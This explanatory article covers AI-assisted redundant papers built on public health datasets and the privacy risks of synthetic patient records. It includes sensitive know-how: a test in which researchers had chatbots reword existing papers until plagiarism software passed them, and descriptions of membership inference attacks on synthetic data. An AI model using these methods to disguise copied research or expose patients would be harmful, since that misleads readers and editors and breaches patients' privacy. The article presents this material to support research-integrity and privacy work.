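| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the first jump. Nearly all of that year's 33 papers must have been written without it. Chatbots may well have sped up the later growth, but the search can't show which authors used one. Authorship also shifted toward China. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author based there, compared with 292 of the 316 published since.

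Many of the findings are probably false. Anyone who tests enough variables will find some that seem linked to a disease by chance, so researchers who test many should require stronger evidence for each. Authors who publish one variable per paper avoid this correction. When Suchak and colleagues applied it to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the reported links remained statistically significant.

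Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the count to 36 health datasets. They forecast each dataset's publications from its growth up to 2022. Nine datasets, including NHANES and the US collection of reports on drug side effects, exceeded their forecasts and also showed increasingly uniform titles. The nine produced 23,005 papers in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Publications on NHANES broke with their trend in 2023 and those on drug side effects in 2024, while those on two other datasets accelerated most in 2025. These staggered dates suggest that a recipe spread from one dataset to the next, perhaps with chatbots making it easier to follow, since one would expect the datasets to take off together if chatbots were the only cause. Some of the growth may be legitimate, because UK Biobank, one of the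 nine, released new data over the period.

### Matching papers by study design

The recipe resembles the template behind the net neutrality comments, with slots for a predictor, a disease and a population. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used the slots to find papers that repeat one another. They treated each paper as a record with fields and ignored its wording:

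1. They collected 15,597 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that mentioned NHANES, then removed 1,707 that were comments or concerned a separate Korean survey.
2. They listed 217 exposures (possible causes or predictors, such as vitamin D) and 162 outcomes (such as depression), and replaced synonyms with a standard term. "Depressive symptoms" became "depression".
3. A program searched the titles for these terms, which left 3,465 papers, and the team grouped those with the same exposure and outcome.
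4. The researchers read the titles and abstracts. They counted papers as redundant if they differed only in details such as the survey years, the participants' sex or a slightly different age range. They did not count studies of special groups, such as cancer survivors.

Researchers found 411 redundant papers on 156 pairings of exposure and outcome, spread over 112 journals. In 67 cases, a journal published a paper on a pairing it had already covered, and 29 of these cases were in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

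The team recorded each paper's statistical method but did not match on it. Matching on method would have added little, because nearly all the papers used logistic or linear regression.

Two papers that Suchak and colleagues list show how the comparison works. Both concern the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts.

| Field | PubMed no. 38027115 (2023) | PubMed no. 38974989 (2024) |
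|---|---|---|
| Dataset | NHANES | NHANES |
| Exposure | immune-inflammation index | immune-inflammation index |
| Outcome | diabetes | diabetes |
| Population | adults | general US population |
| Survey years | 2017–2020 | 2003–2018 |

These papers are redundant under Maupin and colleagues' rules because the first three fields match and the differences in the last two don't count. Paraphrasing either paper would not change the result, since any paper has to include what was studied. An author could still avoid this classification by restricting the study to an unusual group or choosing an exposure that is missing from the list.

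### Replication, coincidence or copying

Matching fields don't show why two papers match. The survey recruits new people for every round, so the two diabetes papers share only the 2017–2018 participants, and one could defend the second paper as a partial replication. But neither paper used all the available data, which covered 1999 to 2020, so the authors may have picked years that gave a significant result. Two teams may also have had the same idea independently.

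Coincidence could explain many of the matches. The lists of exposures and outcomes allow 35,154 pairings. If the pairing in each of the 3,465 papers were random, about 325 papers would share one with another paper, not far below the 411 that the team found. Nearly all of them would be in groups of two, though, with only about five larger groups. The team found 95 groups of two and 61 larger ones, including three with six papers each. This comparison is rough, because researchers favor popular topics and the team set aside studies of special populations. Still, it suggests that a group of two is weak evidence of copying and that a group of six deserves a closer look.

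Redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, about 17-fold, while all papers using NHANES only doubled. The growth in redundant papers is also less striking when compared with the single-predictor papers that Suchak and colleagues counted, which are the most likely to duplicate one another. These grew about sixfold in the same period, even though the count omits the last months of 2024.

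For three of the largest groups, Maupin and colleagues found that authors had often submitted their papers at about the same time. These authors could not have copied each other's published work, but they could have bought their papers from one paper mill, a business that writes manuscripts and sells the authorship. The papers would then be like manuscripts copied from a lost original. Maupin and colleagues see "no other plausible explanation" for the overall surge than hidden common authorship. But they concede that the papers alone can't distinguish paper mills from researchers who use AI to work in a field they don't know well.

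Redundant papers can mislead readers whatever their origin. Three of them reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more careful study of NHANES data found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues counted 30 citations to the three papers and 2 to the more careful study.

### Three papers rewritten by chatbots

The same team tested whether plagiarism software would catch a deliberate copy. They chose three pairings that journals had already published five or six times, then told chatbots to rewrite the existing papers so the text was different enough to avoid detection. They changed the survey years and altered the numbers to fit, then corrected the chatbots' mistakes by hand. Each manuscript took about two hours.

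On 26 August 2025 they ran the results through iThenticate, which many publishers use to compare submissions with published text.

| Exposure and outcome | Chatbot | Total similarity | Closest single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidative balance score, chronic kidney disease | ChatGPT 4o | 14% | 2% |
| Body Roundness Index, infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% |
| Life's Essential 8 (a heart health score), gum disease | ChatGPT 5 | 26% | 5% |

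The totals exclude the reference lists. Under guidance from the publisher Springer Nature, a match of 1% to 5% with a single source is generally not a sign of plagiarism. The team also used 30% as the limit for the total. All three manuscripts would have passed by these standards.

Three manuscripts are too few to estimate how often the software fails. The team also did not run papers with new findings on the same topics through it, so it is unclear whether copies score any higher than honest papers, which also have to describe the survey and its methods. The test covered only the software, and Maupin and colleagues don't suggest that the manuscripts would get past a careful editor or reviewer. But if a submission fails the software check, a chatbot can reword it until it passes. A search by exposure and outcome would have found the five or six papers that each manuscript repeated.

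### Tortured phrases

Older rewriting software replaced words with synonyms one at a time, so it might turn "heart failure" into "heart disappointment". Editors could spot such phrases without finding the source. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov called them "tortured phrases" in a 2021 paper, and research-integrity investigators began searching for them. The phrases also help trace the source, because a reader can often guess the original term and search for it.

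A language model keeps a fixed term such as "heart failure" or replaces it with another term that doctors use. Maupin and colleagues' three manuscripts contained no tortured phrases, and Spick and colleagues say that such phrases are not typical of the formulaic papers, possibly because paper mills have adapted. Another possible reason is that many of these papers are not paraphrases. An author who has a chatbot describe a new analysis has no source text to disguise.

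### Authors who don't exist

Language models leave traces of their own, such as reused names. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, August 2026) reports on researchers who appear on many papers but don't exist. One of the names, Elena Vasquez, had also been used for the supposed founder of a company that sold AI-generated medical research as "human."

The report drew on *The Ghost Couple* (2026), in which Brzozowski and Chung asked models to invent experts and counted the names. They used 30 prompts for a single expert and 30 for a pair.

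| Model family | Favourite name | Highest share of single-expert answers | Usual partner | Highest share of pair answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | about 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | none | – |

The habit also changes between versions. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in about two thirds of the single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in 6% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a name can be a clue to which model wrote a text and roughly when.

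Brzozowski and Chung then searched Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journal titles missing from the main registry of scholarly publications. They found 1,655 papers attributed to these journals. The uploaders had dated the papers between 2020 and 2023, but Zenodo gives each upload a permanent identifier, and its records showed that 99% of the papers received theirs in March or April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

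That is less than 5% of the collection, so searching for the name alone would have missed nearly all of it. The tested models did not favour the names of the other frequent authors, such as Liam Chen, who had 74 papers. The papers shared a journal, a false date and an empty field where genuine uploads link to the publisher's version. These fields also distinguished them from six genuine papers in a real journal with a similar name.

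An invented author's name can help identify the model that produced a paper, but not the source record. Two papers by "Elena Vasquez" may have nothing in common except the model that chose the name, and real people have that name too. Some fake papers mix names associated with different models. One on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, lists Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors. Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may soon stop identifying a particular model, because pages that contain them are entering the training data of all models.

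### What publishers and data owners have done

*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, a checklist for authors who use public datasets, came out in July 2025. That September, PLOS, a non-profit publisher, announced stricter standards for such studies, covering the research question and the age of the data. The publisher Frontiers, whose journals had carried 29% of the redundant papers, announced its own changes the same month. By October, two large publishers were automatically rejecting most submissions that relied on public health datasets, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

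Frontiers now requires new experimental validation or additional data from the authors' own institution. It rejected more than 12,000 simple analyses of public data in 2025, including over 3,000 based on NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of MedPage Today's reporting. The rule is easy to apply because editors don't have to find a matching paper, but it also excludes the first paper on a question and any honest replication. Maupin and colleagues warn that such measures may divert weak papers to other datasets or journals instead of reducing their number.

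The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which owns the NHANES survey, has kept the data public. On 26 January 2026 it published advice to authors and editors on analysing the data correctly, for example by weighting the sample (NCHS, 2026). It said that US law requires agencies to make data public by default, and that the people who conduct and publish studies are responsible for their quality. Authors and editors who use the advice should catch bad statistics, but a paper can follow all of it and still repeat five other papers.

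Whether to restrict the data is disputed. Maupin, Spick and Geifman argue for safeguards in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (2025). Lumbard and Routledge, two editors at *PLOS Medicine*, argue in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (2025) that open data is itself a defence against fraud, which makes sense where outsiders can rerun an analysis. Spick and colleagues' own figures cast some doubt on restrictions. Three of their nine datasets already required an application, credentials or an institutional licence, and publications using TriNetX, the licensed collection of hospital records, still grew eightfold in three years.

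Maupin and colleagues also propose that publishers share a register of submissions in the affected fields. Like a bank facing synthetic identities, a journal may receive only one member of a family. If the register recorded the dataset, exposure and outcome of every manuscript, an editor could see when other journals were considering the same study and ask the authors about it before any journal published it.

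## Synthetic patient records and the people behind them

Tracing a variant to its source helps editors catch copied papers, but it harms patients when the source is their medical record. Privacy law often stops hospitals and statistics offices from publishing records that researchers want, so some train a generative model on the real records and publish the artificial rows it produces. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists such releases from the US National Institutes of Health (COVID-19 records), Public Health England (cancer), the French public health system and Israel's register of live births.

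A release of synthetic records can expose a person in two ways. One artificial row may be a near copy of a patient's record, which makes it a variant with a single source. Or the release as a whole may show that someone's record was in the training data, even though no row resembles that person. Trying to show this is called a membership inference attack, which outsiders also use on language models. How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Few people mind being known as a former patient of a city hospital, but being in an HIV clinic's data effectively reveals a diagnosis.

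### How a model makes the rows

The simplest generator in the studies below, IndHist, counts how often each value occurs in each column and draws every column separately, so it can produce a record of an 85-year-old with a premature baby. BayNet avoids most such mistakes by learning which columns depend on which, so that the diagnosis it draws suits the patient's age. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted rows, then turn pure noise into new rows. A language model generates each row as text, after being fine-tuned on the table or given some real rows in its prompt.

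Every generator learns from all the patients in its training data, so most synthetic rows have no single source record. But a model that fits that data too closely can reproduce one patient's row with small changes.

### Distance to closest record

The most popular check for this is the distance to closest record (DCR). For an artificial row s, it is the distance to the nearest real row x in the training data:

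DCR(s) = min d(s, x)

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes its purpose as catching a publisher who has slightly altered the training data and called it synthetic. To know what counts as too close, the publisher also measures how far held-out rows are from the training data. These are records of real patients that the model never saw, so their closeness can't come from copying.

In an invented example with four columns, the distance between two records is the difference in age divided by 100, plus the difference in days divided by 20, plus 1 if the sex differs, plus 1 if the diagnosis differs.

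| Row | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | Days in hospital | Nearest training row | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 34 | F | asthma | 2 | | |
| Training B | 71 | M | stroke | 12 | | |
| Training C | 46 | F | porphyria | 5 | | |
| Synthetic 1 | 36 | F | asthma | 4 | A | 0.12 |
| Synthetic 2 | 68 | M | stroke | 10 | B | 0.13 |
| Synthetic 3 | 29 | M | porphyria | 8 | C | 1.32 |
| Held-out 1 | 37 | F | asthma | 3 | A | 0.08 |
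| Held-out 2 | 66 | M | stroke | 13 | B | 0.10 |
| Held-out 3 | 44 | M | asthma | 6 | A | 1.30 |

The usual test compares the 5th percentiles of the two sets of distances. With three rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the smallest value. The synthetic rows pass, at 0.12 against 0.08, and would also pass on the average or at any other percentile.

Yet the release exposes patient C. Porphyria is rare, only C had it in the training data, and a generator of this kind does not produce diagnoses absent from that data. If C is the only person in town with porphyria, the third synthetic row shows that C was in the hospital's file. The distances do not reveal this, because that row differs from C in age, sex and length of stay. The closest synthetic row to C is the first, an asthma patient, at a distance of 1.15.

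A variant in *ReMIA* (2026) counts how many training rows are closer to the synthetic data than to the held-out data, and treats a share well above 50% as a leak. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) compares average distances over the numerical columns only, which would ignore C's diagnosis, but it also runs two membership inference attacks. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) reports a distance-based "disclosure risk" of 0.0% for three medical datasets and 0.258% for a fourth, and it also simulates attacks.

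*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) makes a more general objection, that the measure averages over people when privacy has to hold for each of them. The measure can also overstate the risk. When many real patients are nearly alike, a properly generated synthetic row will be close to one of them without revealing anything about that patient.

### Distance against attack

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether releases that pass the distance test resist membership inference. For the older generators, IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN, it used three public datasets: Adult (48,842 records from the 1994 US census), a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and a 1% sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. The nine combinations of generator and dataset produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables.

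For each of 100 unusual people per combination, the researchers generated tables with and without that person in the training data and measured how well an attack told the two apart. The score is an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed, even when the team added a test for identical rows and a third distance test. In most combinations, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the 100 people, and for some it exceeded 0.8. BayNet's tables from the British census failed the combined test 12% of the time, but the attack did equally well on the tables that passed. Average distance did not correlate with the attack's success on individual people.

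The team then made ten tables with each of two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. All passed the distance test. In most cases, an attacker with only the table identified more than 5% of the training records with no false alarms. An attacker with the model identified more than 20% for every TabDDPM table. Each test included only 200 records from outside the training data, so finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

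The most exposed person was the only one in the Adult dataset with the native country "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN produced that country in 92% of cases when the person was in the training data and never otherwise. Someone who only checked for the country would therefore be right 96% of the time about whether the person was in the training data. The distance test passed all these tables, for the same reason as in the porphyria example.

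The distance test clearly fails in this case, but the case overstates what a stranger could learn. Many people in the United States in 1994 were born in the Netherlands, so seeing the country in a table would show only that one of them was in the data. The attack works so well because the Adult dataset contains only one such person. The attackers in these tests also know the target's full record and have similar records to practise on, which would be true of few real attackers.

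### Why outliers stay exposed

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (*Synthetic Data*, 2020) had already found that the risk falls mostly on unusual people. They took samples of 1,000 records from Adult and from Texas hospital discharges and generated tables of the same size with IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN. Their attack targeted five randomly chosen people and five outliers from each dataset. In the hospital data, the outliers had very high charges or an unusually severe illness and risk of death.

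The study measured privacy gain, which is 1 if an attacker learns nothing from the synthetic table about whether a person's record was in the real one, and 0 if the synthetic table exposes the person as fully as the real table would. Random patients scored close to 1. In one attack on the hospital data, four of the five outliers averaged below 0.8 with all three generators, and one scored below 0.005 with CTGAN, which is almost no protection.

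A typical patient barely changes any statistic the model learns. But an outlier may have the highest charge in the file or be the only example of a category, and the model can't reproduce the column faithfully without including that value. Publishers could delete outliers' records before training, but researchers often want synthetic data to study rare cases.

Which outliers were exposed also depended on the generator and on what the attacker looked at. IndHist, which ignores all relations between columns, gave every Adult outlier a privacy gain of at least 0.64 against one attack. Against an attack based on correlations between columns, the lowest gain fell below 0.32, and a different person had it. A hospital therefore can't predict whom a release will expose.

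Conventional anonymisation also protected outliers unevenly. Stadler and colleagues followed a procedure described by NHS England, which removes rare values and caps extreme ones. It protected two of the hospital outliers almost completely, but the other three had privacy gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. BayNet raised the minimum gain for those three to 0.48 but gave one of the other two less protection.

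### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about membership, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. The generator adds random noise while it learns, so that the published table would have been almost as likely without any given person. For every person and every possible set of tables:

P(table, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(table, without the person)

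Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any output, to a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means more noise. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a patient's record was in the source data can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, and over 99.99% for ε = 10. At ε = 10 the guarantee is almost meaningless, although real attacks are usually much less accurate than the formula allows.

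The differential privacy guarantee covers only calculations that follow its rules. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators, PrivBay and PATEGAN, at ε = 0.1, where every person's privacy gain should be at least 0.95. Two of the five outliers in the hospital data scored below 0.1. Both programs had read each column's range and list of categories directly from the real data, outside the protected calculation. When the team supplied this information from another source, most outliers were as safe as the theory predicts.

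Protecting patient records reduces the accuracy of models trained on them. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 records to predict a patient's risk of death, in five classes. The classifiers were 72.2% accurate when trained on real data, 70.5% on conventionally anonymised data, 68.0% on BayNet's synthetic data, and 62.0% on PrivBay's at ε = 10. With 5,000 records the gap was smaller, with PrivBay reaching 68.4% and real data 74.2%.

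Simple totals were affected more. The average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real data, but above $218,000 in BayNet's tables when the column ranges came from another year's data. Using the true ranges cut BayNet's error from about $215,000 to $9,000, but it also left three of the five outliers with a gain of 0.35 or less, even under differential privacy.

### Anonymeter

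Membership attacks of this kind require a publisher to train many models for each person tested. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces Anonymeter, a tool that takes less computation and needs only the published table, the training data and a control group of real people whose records were not used to train the generator. It measures the three risks that European regulators named in 2014.

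- Singling out means that the attacker can describe exactly one person in the real data. A guess might be that it contains just one 65-year-old man from a certain postal area.
- Linkability means that the table helps an attacker join two partial records of one person. One file might hold a patient's sex and postal area, and another a patient's age and number of heart attacks.
- Inference means that the attacker can work out an unknown detail, such as a diagnosis, from known ones.

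The control group separates leaks from ordinary knowledge. A good synthetic table will show that smokers get more lung disease, and an attacker can apply that to any smoker. Anonymeter therefore counts only the extra success on people who were in the training data:

risk = (success on training people − success on control people) / (1 − success on control people)

If the attacker is right about 90% of the people in the training data and 80% of the people in the control group, the risk is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. This means the synthetic data leaked half of the information that the attacker could not infer from general knowledge.

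Giomi and colleagues ran the tool on Adult, the Texas hospital data and the 1940 US census, using CTGAN with and without differential privacy, with privacy budgets from 11 to 32. Their usefulness score, out of 100, measures how well the synthetic table preserves the original statistics.

| Data | Generator | Singling out | Linkability | Inference | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CTGAN | 5.5% | 0.12% | 1.6% | 88 |
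| Adult | private CTGAN | 4.4% | 0.07% | 1.1% | 79 |
| Texas hospitals | CTGAN | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.98% | 88 |
| Texas hospitals | private CTGAN | 0.49% | 0.07% | 0.95% | 71 |
| 1940 census | CTGAN | 0.42% | 0.29% | 2.9% | 74 |
| 1940 census | private CTGAN | 0.33% | 0.06% | 1.3% | 63 |

The low linkability figures support the common belief that synthetic rows don't correspond one to one with real people, but they are weaker evidence for the Adult dataset. To calibrate the tool, the team built tables with a known share of copied real rows, and the reported risk generally rose in step with that share. On Adult, though, linkability stayed at 20% or less even when a large part of the table was copied, because the dataset has few columns and many people have similar values in them.

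### The case for the defence

Supporters of synthetic data can argue from these numbers that the alarming results concern a few hand-picked people. Giomi and colleagues criticize Stadler's method for this reason and prefer to test attacks on thousands of people chosen at random. Pilgram and colleagues asked thirteen privacy experts similar questions over three rounds of voting. The panel agreed that publishers should measure risk for all records, not for a preselected "vulnerable" group, and that a person's presence in the source data matters only if the attacker would learn something new from it.

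Low base rates also help protect people in the data. Suppose a table covers 1,000 of a city's 100,000 adults, and an attack correctly flags 18% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. If an attacker ran it on the whole city, it would flag 180 people who are in the data and 990 who are not, so most of the flags would be wrong.

But the panel agreed that publishers should not use similarity on its own as evidence of privacy, and that a privacy budget ε means little unless it is close to zero. The risk also extends beyond hand-picked people. Yao and colleagues ran their attack on all 1,000 people in one BayNet table made from the Adult dataset. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every table passed the distance tests.

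The size of the training file probably explains part of the disagreement. Each person has more influence on the synthetic data when the file holds 1,000 records than when it holds the 39,000 to 50,000 that Giomi and colleagues used. Large national releases may therefore be fairly safe for most people even though a small clinic's table is not.

### Tables written by language models

Language models are attractive for small datasets because they can extend a table from a few dozen example rows without training. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 35 public tables to compare three such models with conventionally trained generators, giving them 32, 64 or 128 real rows. They ran several attacks on each table and kept the most successful.

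| Generator | Average AUC of the best attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.587 |
| TabPFN v2, a model built for tables | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.667 |
| CTGAN, TVAE and TabDiff, trained on each table | 0.580–0.627 |
| SMOTE, which blends neighbouring real rows | 0.831 |

The language models differ more from one another than they do from the trained generators. Attackers found about 14 percentage points more members on average with Llama than with the safest trained generator. The paper's headline figure of 54 points is the largest gap. Giving the models fewer examples increased leakage, and Llama's AUC rose from 0.625 with 128 rows to 0.713 with 32. Asking for fewer rows at a time, lowering the randomness and adding summary statistics to the prompt considerably reduced the worst leakage.

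Language models can also leak patient data in a way that distance measures don't detect. They write a number digit by digit, so they can copy most of a patient's digits while changing the value a lot. If a real bill is 10,437 and the synthetic one is 90,437, the amounts are far apart but differ in only one digit. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between rows as text and could sometimes identify every training row exactly, in cases where distance-based attacks did no better than chance. Averaged over all 315 runs per model, the results were modest, with an AUC of 0.63 for Llama 3.3 and 0.54 for GPT-4o mini.

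Ward and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on five tables. RealTabFormer, whose training enforces a minimum distance from the real records, leaked the most, with attack AUCs from 0.59 to 0.70. Publishing more rows increased the leakage. The attack did no better than chance on CTGAN and TVAE, but this shows only that they don't copy digits, and Yao and colleagues found other leaks in CTGAN. The attack also did no better than chance on a differentially private language model, but that model's output was too poor to train classifiers that beat chance. Ward and colleagues got a better compromise by making the model choose slightly less likely digits as it wrote, which defeated their attack with little loss of quality.

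These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025 on general public tables, so they give little idea of how much a current model would leak from a hospital's file.

### What European regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on anonymisation in July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Anonymous data falls outside EU data protection law, so publishers have a strong interest in how it is defined.

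The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it meets three criteria: it contains no unique combination of values that relates to one individual, nobody can link it to other records of the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about someone from it. Data that fails any of them needs further analysis. For synthetic data, the EDPB warns particularly about inference, because someone could query the table with what they already know about a person and learn something new.

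The EDPB suggests comparing a release made with a person's record to one made without it to decide whether an inference depends on that record. Stadler's and Yao's teams made essentially this comparison, and differential privacy limits how much the two versions can differ. A distance test does not compare them. The EDPB also treats membership as a possible disclosure in itself.

An attack can succeed under the draft even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. This is a stricter test than averaging over thousands of people. However, in one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker who guesses every employee's salary and gets one right does not count as successful, because the attacker can't tell which guess is correct.

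The result also depends on who holds the data. In another example, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses under tight security and concludes that the patients' friends and relatives, who could recognise them, are very unlikely to see it. A hospital that posts a synthetic table on the web can't conclude the same, because patient C's neighbours can download it.
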